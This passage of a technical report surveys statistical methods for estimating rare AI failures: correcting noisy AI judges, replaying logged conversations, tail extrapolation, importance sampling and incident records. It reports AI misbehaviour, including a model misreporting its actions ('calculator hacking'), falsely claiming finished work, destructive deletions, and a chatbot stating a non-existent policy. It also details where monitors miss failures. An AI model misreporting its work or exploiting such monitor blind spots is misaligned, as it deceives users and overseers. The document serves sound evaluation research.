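Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into the measured rate that it would produce, then require the observed rate to fall below that by a safety margin. The margin grows as knowledge of the judge's errors gets worse. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Applying their formula to the example, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving the system, gives much less useful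 limits:

| Harmless sessions used to measure specificity | Lowest limit the operator could certify |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 5,300 failures |
| 1,000,000 | about 660 failures |
| Specificity known exactly | about 290 failures |

These figures assume that the validation set happens to give the correct specificity of 99.9%. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the difference between a judge with known error rates and one with estimated error rates. In their experiments, every practical method performed worse than the version with known rates.

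Published evaluations already have this problem at much higher base rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often AI models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, it estimates the judge's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates are negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates specificity from 94 negative cases, three of which the judge mislabelled. The formula gives a negative result for any measured rate below 3.2%, so the paper sets those results to zero. That cutoff is about 2,500 times the failure rate in the example.

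Some teams do not correct their main reported rate by default. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a judge for the rest. Because the judge flags too much, the paper also gives a corrected rate, but only as a sensitivity analysis. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The example is far above that threshold, with a false-alarm rate that is 99% of the measured rate.

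Assuming that every session in a random sample is harmless saves labels and is accurate enough for comparing the workload that two monitors create. It can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate here, because the estimate would equal the measured failure rate and the corrected count would always be zero.

It is better for people to read the 8,080 sessions that the judge flagged, which would take about 670 hours. They would confirm 80 failures, and the estimate of total failures would no longer depend on the judge's specificity. The operator would only have to divide 80 by the judge's recall, although measuring recall still requires finding failures that the judge missed.

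### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its recall or specificity. People label a random sample of sessions that the judge has also labelled. The estimate is

θ̂ = (judge's average over the other sessions) + (average of human label minus judge label in the sample)

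In the second term, a false alarm counts as −1 and a missed failure as +1. The formula is nearly the doubly robust one from earlier, with the judge's verdict as the predicted outcome.

If people label 10,000 random stored sessions, they should find about 10 false alarms and most likely no failures. With exactly 10 false alarms, the estimated failure rate is 0.101% − 0.1% = 0.001%, or 80 failures. With nine, the estimate is 880 failures, and with eleven it is −720.

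Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also study PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ chosen to minimise the variance. With yes-or-no labels and the best weight, no standard estimator that uses the same data does better in large samples. Their formulas give these results for the example with 10,000 human labels:

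| Method | Standard deviation of the estimated number of failures |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 283 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 282 |
| PPI | 2,530 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with recall already known | 3,170 |

Ordinary PPI is nine times less precise than ignoring the judge, because it adds the random variation in the judge's false alarms to the estimate. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight of about 1%, so its estimate is barely better than one from the human labels alone. Since 99% of the sessions the judge flags are harmless, its flags provide little information about the number of failures. The judge is still very useful for choosing which sessions people should read, because the 8,080 flagged sessions contain 80 of the 100 failures.

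Judges are much more helpful when outcomes are common. Chen and colleagues simulated base rates from 10% to 90%, then tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, where each side won about half the time. People's choices were available for a tenth of the comparisons, roughly 40 to 50. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Treating the judge's verdicts as correct gave narrow intervals that, for some pairs of chatbots, never contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions.

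The methods also need different human labels. PPI needs labels for a random sample of the sessions whose failure rate it estimates, but it works even if the judge is much worse on some sessions than on others. Rogan–Gladen can use labels from other sessions, provided that the judge's recall and specificity are the same on them. This helps when failures are rare, because a random sample of 10,000 sessions will probably contain none, whereas an operator that has collected 100 known failures can run the judge on them to measure its recall. But if those are mostly failures that an earlier monitor found easy to recognise, the measured recall will be too high.

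Both methods treat human labels as correct. If a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless session in the random sample as a failure, the PPI estimate rises by 800 failures.

### Reusing human labels for a different model

Developers release new models often, so they have a reason to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on every model's sessions. Suppose a new model causes 100 failures, as the old one did, but writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 99.9% to 99.89%. A developer who used the old specificity in the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate 1,101 failures and conclude that the new model caused 11 times as many as the old one.

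*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction divides any mismatch in error rates by r + s − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J. J is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge, so the correction magnifies the mismatch more when the judge is less informative.

Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy were:

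| Method | Gemma's lead in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, reusing Qwen's labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Reusing labels made the raw error worse and produced an interval entirely in favour of the wrong model. PPI++ favoured the right model, but its interval also missed the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the judge's J didn't clearly differ between the models, reusing labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

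PPI++ doesn't solve the problem if it also uses another model's labels. Fiedler proves that avoiding bias then requires a weight of 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model before relying on shared labels. This check isn't sensitive enough for rare failures, because J can look the same for two models whose false-alarm rates differ by 0.01 points.

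### An ordering agent whose judge found problems that went nowhere

The corrections above assume that the judge's verdict is included in the statistics. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders and found that most of its judge's observations were left out. The system ran on generated test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. People then read the transcripts and recorded the problems they found.

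In one batch, people identified nine recurring patterns of failure, and the automated system had caught two of them (95% interval for recall, 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 separate defects, and the automated check passed every conversation (95% interval for recall, 0% to 14%). According to the paper, the same check caught the two patterns in the first batch. But the conversation numbers suggest that the second batch includes the first, in which case the check would have passed every conversation in both, so the two results probably describe different parts of the automated system.

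The judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the reply. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. Half of the 30 failure patterns that people confirmed over the whole project matched none of these three criteria, including losing track of the shopping cart, mishandling the customer's confirmation of an order and ignoring an allergy.

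A separate pass-or-fail check, which didn't use the judge's scores or notes, decided whether a conversation counted as a failure. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 bug notes, none of which caused a conversation to fail. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice, the closest criterion it had.

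Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects, and that the scoring criteria and the disconnected check caused most of the misses. The evidence about the disconnected check is strong because it comes from the system's code and records. The judge's accuracy is less clear. It wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but two people who labelled a sample of 80 without seeing its output found defects in only 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). Many of the notes may therefore have been false alarms, and connecting them to the check could have failed many good conversations.

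No correction can recover the true rate from the check's result of zero. With p = 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is s − 1, which is zero or negative whatever the recall. If a judge with a known recall of 20% flagged none of 100 conversations, the true rate would be at most about 15% by the rule of three. But a check that doesn't cover quality problems has a recall of zero for them, so a result of zero sets no upper limit on their rate.

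The evidence comes from one system with one brand, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The test conversations also deliberately included many situations that the system handled badly, so its recall on ordinary orders may be higher. Few of the defects would count as catastrophic. The disconnected check is still a warning for any operator that reports a failure rate of zero. An operator can test for this fault by inserting conversations with known failures and seeing whether the reported rate changes.

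### Errors tied to the kind of failure

AI judges tend to miss particular kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge did better on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than on problems that required comparing several turns. For example, a customer might mention a dairy allergy and then confirm an order that already contained milk. If a judge instead missed a random 20% of failures, dividing the confirmed failures by 0.8 would give the right total on average.

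The misses in the study of agent add-ons also had patterns, such as code that assembled a web address piece by piece, malicious instructions in innocent-sounding language, and code that ran only under certain conditions. Recall ranged from 78% to 87% across the four vulnerability categories, but the samples were too small to show that these differences were real.

An overall recall figure is valid only for the mix of failures on which someone measured it. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrongful deletions and 20% of password leaks:

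| | Deletions | Leaks | Failures caught | Estimate using 80% recall | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Second month | 20 | 80 | 35 | 44 | 100 |

The number of failures hasn't changed, but the operator would report that it had fallen by more than half. Measuring recall separately for deletions and leaks would correct the error in this example. But the operator can't measure recall for a kind of failure that nobody has discovered, because there are no known examples of it.

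Running the judge several times reduces only the random part of its error. If each run independently misses 20% of failures, a majority vote of three runs catches about 90%. But if the judge never flags leaked passwords, the majority vote will miss them too.

Shen and colleagues address uneven errors by grouping cases by the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates separately in each group. On two public data sets, of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% and 30%, respectively, compared with the best alternatives. The method works best when the judge's confidence is low on the cases it mislabels. If the judge labels a new kind of failure as harmless with high confidence, that failure is grouped with millions of ordinary sessions, where a small sample checked by humans is unlikely to include it.

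## Replaying logged conversations and extrapolating to rarer failures

An audit counts failures after they have happened, but a developer about to replace its model wants to know the new model's failure rate before release. The old model's log can help, because it records what real users ask for and how often. The developer can then replace the outdated replies by running the same requests through the new model.

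### How replay works

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach, which they call deployment simulation, in work from July 2026. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
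4. Label the replies with a fixed judge. The share that shows each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model to free up disk space, and it asked which files mattered. Replay cuts the conversation off after the user's request and has the new model respond in a test environment. If the new model deletes a whole folder, the judge records a failure, but the user loses no files.

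Replay regenerates one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or how a small mistake grows across twenty turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the judge graded only the last reply in both simulated and real conversations, so these experiments covered only failures that are visible in a single reply.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than conventional test transcripts do. When the researchers had a model classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

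### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from producing hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished work. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Even the rarest category was nearly twice as common as the failures in the worked example's stored sessions. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before any team member had seen the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

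Replay was better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common than a conventional test, which used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the conventional test in 7 (54%). Three of the conventional test's six misses concerned extremist content. None of the four models produced such content in response to the test's prompts, so it could not rank them. The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with replay right in 20 of 27 cases and the conventional test in 16.

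Replay was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the outcome. For GPT-5.4, they were not more accurate overall than simply assuming that the new model misbehaves as often as the old one (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their replay system, which matters most when the true rate barely changes. One possible remedy is to replay the old model too, then multiply its real failure rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's. Any bias common to both replays would then cancel out.

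The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The old model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages came from the right population, any remaining gap had to come from the replay system. This gap explained most of the worst errors, and without it the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which differed from the version that served real users. They have since changed that software.

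Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, an AI model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

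The forecast and the observed failure rate both depend on the same judge, so a good match between them doesn't validate the judge. If the judge misses half of all failures, both rates halve and the forecast still looks accurate.

### Conversations that replay leaves out

The main study excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, users who had opted out, and enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic. Its forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations. If businesses give the model riskier work than the people in the sample do, the forecasts are too low for the service as a whole.

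The check after release can't reveal this, because it applies the same exclusions. In the worked example, 1 in 80,000 stored sessions fails, compared with 1 in 50,000 of all sessions. If a new model behaved exactly like the old one, a perfect replay of the stored sessions would forecast 1 in 80,000, and the failure rate in new stored sessions would match that forecast.

The conversations also change over time. Across the categories, the typical variation in a misbehaviour's rate during a single model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions explain some of this, but Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than a long historical sample.

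Outside researchers have no access to private logs, so the team also replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough outside check on common misbehaviour in chats, but WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work.

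Replay alone can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release covered about 700,000 real conversations and could rule out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. That limit assumes the audit would detect any kind that occurs ten times.

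Generating many replies to each logged message helps a developer find failures that ordinary requests trigger only rarely, but not failures triggered only by requests missing from the sample.

### Extrapolating from the highest failure scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous unseen requests will be. For each request they test, they measure p, the probability that a reply will be a failure, rather than just recording whether one reply failed. A request with p = 1 in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its p shows how close the model is to failing.

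They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n requests, the worst one should have a score that about 1 in n requests exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

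ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting back gives its failure probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests suggests that 1 request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is 4/6, or two thirds:

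| Number of requests | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the line holds, ten million requests with one reply each would produce about 13 failures. About 12 of them would come from the riskiest thousandth of requests, and the test included about one request from that group. A test with one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would have had roughly a 1 in 750 chance of producing any failure.

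Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In the dangerous-information tests, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

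Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any text. Real failures can take countless forms, so the developer has to generate replies and count the failures, and 10,000 replies are too few to measure a probability of 1 in a million. A smaller experiment estimated probabilities by counting failures in generated replies. Its predictions of whether the worst request's failure probability would exceed 50% were correct in 75% of cases.

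The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the test requests always came from the same source as the requests they were meant to predict. Extrapolating from a million replayed conversations to ten billion real ones would take a factor of 10,000.

### Why the extrapolation can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically where the errors come from. With ten scores and any realistic deployment size, the method overpredicts on average even when the true tail is perfectly straight. This is partly because chance variation in the ten scores tends to flatten the fitted line, and a flatter line reaches higher scores before S falls to 1/n. Overpredicting is safer than underpredicting, and it fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low.

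The accuracy of these forecasts also depends on the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum computed several scores for WildChat conversations, including reply length and a toxicity rating, and used 5,000 conversations to forecast the maximum among 50,000. The method underpredicted one score and strongly overpredicted toxicity. They suggest that such overprediction happens because some scores have a ceiling and the straight-line extrapolation continues past it.

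The forecast can be much too low if the test contains no example of a rare kind of request that causes failures. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 nearly always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The fitted line would then be the same as in the table and would imply about one failure per million requests, although these requests would add about 100 more. Recalibrating the forecast can't fix this, because a test that misses these requests has the same ten highest scores whether or not they exist.

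Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and rare prompts could make it reveal the password. The extra training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst prompt far less likely to succeed. But the training data included rare prompts of the same type, aimed at other passwords, and a developer can't supply such examples for a kind of failure it hasn't discovered.

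### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights the results to undo the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the deployed model gives reply x, let q(x) be the probability under the altered distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. With k replies drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is

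θ̂ = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

On average, each reply x contributes q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) = h(x) × p(x), and these terms add up to the deployed model's failure rate. The weight p/q corresponds to 1/π in inverse-probability weighting. An analyst with access to both models can calculate p/q exactly, whereas an operator with an incomplete log often has to estimate π.

Suppose a request leads the deployed model to fail in 10 of every million replies, and the altered version fails half the time:

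| Reply | Deployed model | Altered version | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong files | 5 in a million | 40% | 0.0000125 | 400 |
| Leaks a password | 5 in a million | 10% | 0.00005 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99.999% | 50% | 2 | 500 |

The weighted failures add up to 400 × 0.0000125 + 100 × 0.00005 = 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 10 in a million, with a standard deviation of about 5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 47 million replies to be that precise. The gain is smaller in practice because the weights also vary among replies of the same kind.

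The altered distribution must produce every kind of failure reasonably often. If the altered version leaked a password only once in 100,000 replies, 99% of samples of 1,000 replies would contain no leak. Those samples would give an estimate of about 5 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 5.4, and nothing in them would suggest that the true rate was twice as high. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single leak would raise the estimate to about 500 in a million.

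Importance sampling is also sensitive to the judge's false alarms. Harmless replies have an average weight of 2 in the example, so each one that the judge mistakes for a failure adds an average of 2/1,000 to the estimate, or 200 times the true rate. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would make at least one such mistake in about 39% of samples, so people should check any apparent failure with a large weight before it enters the total.

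### Learning where failures are likely

An analyst needs to know roughly where the failures are to construct a good altered distribution, but rare failures provide few examples to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a learned failure predictor to address this problem. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing, and the typical fully trained version fell about once in 110,000 runs. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a predictor on those falls to estimate the failure probability f(x) for each starting position x.

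They then chose starting positions with probability proportional to their natural frequency times the square root of f(x). A position with 100 times the usual risk was therefore chosen 10 times as often as normal, and each fall from it counted a tenth as much. The square root minimises the variance because the same position can lead to a fall in one run and not in the next. The predictor only has to get relative risks right, because the weights cancel the error if it overstates every risk by the same factor.

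For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts took 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 without it. For a simulated racing car, it took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without it.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. That was true of the humanoid, but new AI models sometimes misbehave in new ways. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a predictor trained only on GPT-5's conversations would have had no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random sampling alongside the guided version. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and the estimate comes from the ordinary sample whenever that sample alone finds several failures.

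### Results on language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, begin by showing that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

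The estimator draws replies from an altered copy of the model. Blending this copy with the original can ensure that any reply the original could give remains possible. The estimator matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on a judge.

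Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in judging a whole service. They then took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used a random 30% to forecast the worst failure probabilities among the rest. The forecasts were close, but most of the remaining rewordings had close paraphrases in that 30%, so new requests from real users would be a harder test.

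Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoided judges by choosing a harmless target with an exact definition. They asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that a standard formula rates very hard to read. Importance sampling let them measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with about the same amount of generated text. Their estimates for the rarest events were still rough, and doubling the length of the run changed some of them by nearly their own size.

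Some of the hardest texts repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave them a high probability even though they were unlike anything in the training stories. So the method can reveal odd behaviour that nobody thought to look for. However, it needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event, as a readability formula does. Whether a system wiped the database is a yes-or-no result, so a developer would have to find a graded substitute, such as the number of files deleted.

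*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also uses a graded score, but it breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method tests a batch of prompts, keeps the worst tenth, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If a tenth of the batch crosses the failure threshold after four rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. The method needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

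The researchers measured runaway length in twelve models and runaway repetition in ten of them, using as few as 200 tests per estimate. They generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure that strings together words from another model's vocabulary. Changing that model changed the estimates substantially, and the researchers say to read them "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". An operator can use the estimates to compare models under identical conditions, but can't multiply them by its number of sessions to predict how many failures it will see.

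Methods that work for events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can fail for much rarer ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in which an input makes a small model choose one particular word. Importance sampling over input texts often returned an estimate of exactly zero because it never found such an input. Methods that search the model's internal activations avoided this problem but had other biases.

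The best estimator depended on how errors were weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method usually did better than the strongest alternative. When underestimates counted far more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. An operator worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the alternative, although deliberately overestimating can also lead to expensive reviews that prevent very little harm.

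### The same assumptions as for missing logs

These methods and the corrections for incomplete logs both assume that unseen cases resemble the seen ones in some respect:

| Method | What the analyst assumes | Closest counterpart for incomplete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Future and excluded conversations resemble the sampled ones | Missing at random |
| Extrapolation | The straight line continues beyond the highest observed scores | The outcome model holds for sessions unlike the labelled ones |
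| Importance sampling | The altered distribution produces every kind of failure | Every kind of session has some chance of a label |

A few weeks after release, the developer can compare a replay forecast with real conversations and see how wrong it was, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking. This check is never possible for sessions that nobody stored.

Replay might fill some gaps in the log that depend on the failure itself. If an agent crashes its own logger, the log may still contain the conversation up to the crash. An operator could replay that conversation with the same model in a test environment, with the logger on a separate machine, and record what was lost the first time. The test environment would have to reproduce the conditions that caused the crash, and faithful environments were the weakest part of OpenAI's system.

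The operator cannot replay a conversation that is entirely missing from the logs. A forecast for the whole service therefore still needs an assumption about k, the ratio of the failure rate in unstored sessions to the rate in stored ones. Replaying more stored conversations would not reduce the uncertainty about k.

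## Incident reports, user complaints and crash records

A failure missing from a deployment log may still appear in a court file, a complaint or a police report. Bajaj recounts how an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, although the airline had no such policy. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable. In a log, the chatbot's answer would look like any other polite answer about fares, but the legal case established that it was wrong. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of a component that compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's actual policies.

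Incident reports, user complaints and crash records contain confirmed failures, many of them severe, and often their causes. But they rarely include the total number of sessions, so ten lawsuits could come from ten thousand sessions or ten billion. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported.

### Incidents that became public

Of the 36 verifiable incidents in Bajaj's August 2026 collection, 19 (53%) set off no alarm. The share of these silent failures varied widely by kind:

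| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

The five evaluation failures are silent by definition, because the broken part was the system that should have raised the alarm. Without them, the share of silent incidents is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled only the kind of failure, for 20 incidents, and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon software, an ordinary accounting system rather than AI, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people.

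The 53% is biased downward because undiscovered failures are missing, and upward because an outage that triggers an alarm and lasts ten minutes rarely ends up in court. Bajaj acknowledges that minor failures are underrepresented. Larger public collections, such as the AI Incident Database, also depend on failures becoming public, so a capture–recapture estimate based on two of them would still miss failures that never became public.

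### Searching for drops in users' mood

Most users who are unhappy with a chatbot never sue, but many show it in their next message. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether the model did something wrong that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

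In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user replied that all their data was gone. Without that reply, a judge would have had little reason to suspect the code.

A twofold difference is still a weak signal. If 5% of conversations contain a drop in mood, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of all violations. For comparison, the sessions that the monitor flags in the worked example are about 1,200 times as likely to be failures as the other stored sessions. But the twofold figure covers all violations, including minor ones, and the ratio may be much higher for failures that hurt the user immediately.

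The search will tend to miss failures that don't visibly upset the user. A patient who believes a harmful medical answer may thank the model for it, and so may a criminal who gets useful help. Other users leave without replying, and an agent working overnight may have no user present to respond. When the victim is someone else, finding the failure can depend on luck. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found it only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

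A failure count based on this search would therefore be too low. It would also exclude users whose settings don't allow OpenAI to use their data. Sheahan did compare the results with outside evidence, and the differences the judges found between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched release notes and social media comments. But people who post comments have also noticed a problem, so this comparison can't show how many failures users overlook. A better check would be for people to review a random sample of conversations without a drop in mood. The twofold ratio implies that OpenAI has some estimate of violations in other conversations, but Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates.

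### Crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed

Road crashes are easier to check than chatbot failures because the police and other outsiders keep their own records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, used several such sources to investigate Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), released when the investigation closed, states that Tesla is unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones.

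Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network, so the data arrive only if the car has coverage and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla receives data mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices.

When a crash breaks a car's antenna, it makes its own record more likely to be missing. This is a documented case of data missing not at random, because nothing the car sent before the impact can fully explain the broken antenna. Lost coverage might be a milder problem, since the car's last known location could explain it.

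Both filters make the crash count too low. The airbag filter removes mild crashes, while antenna damage probably removes some of the worst. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US involve an airbag deployment, so comparing one fleet's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes elsewhere would make the fleet look more than five times as safe even if it crashed equally often.

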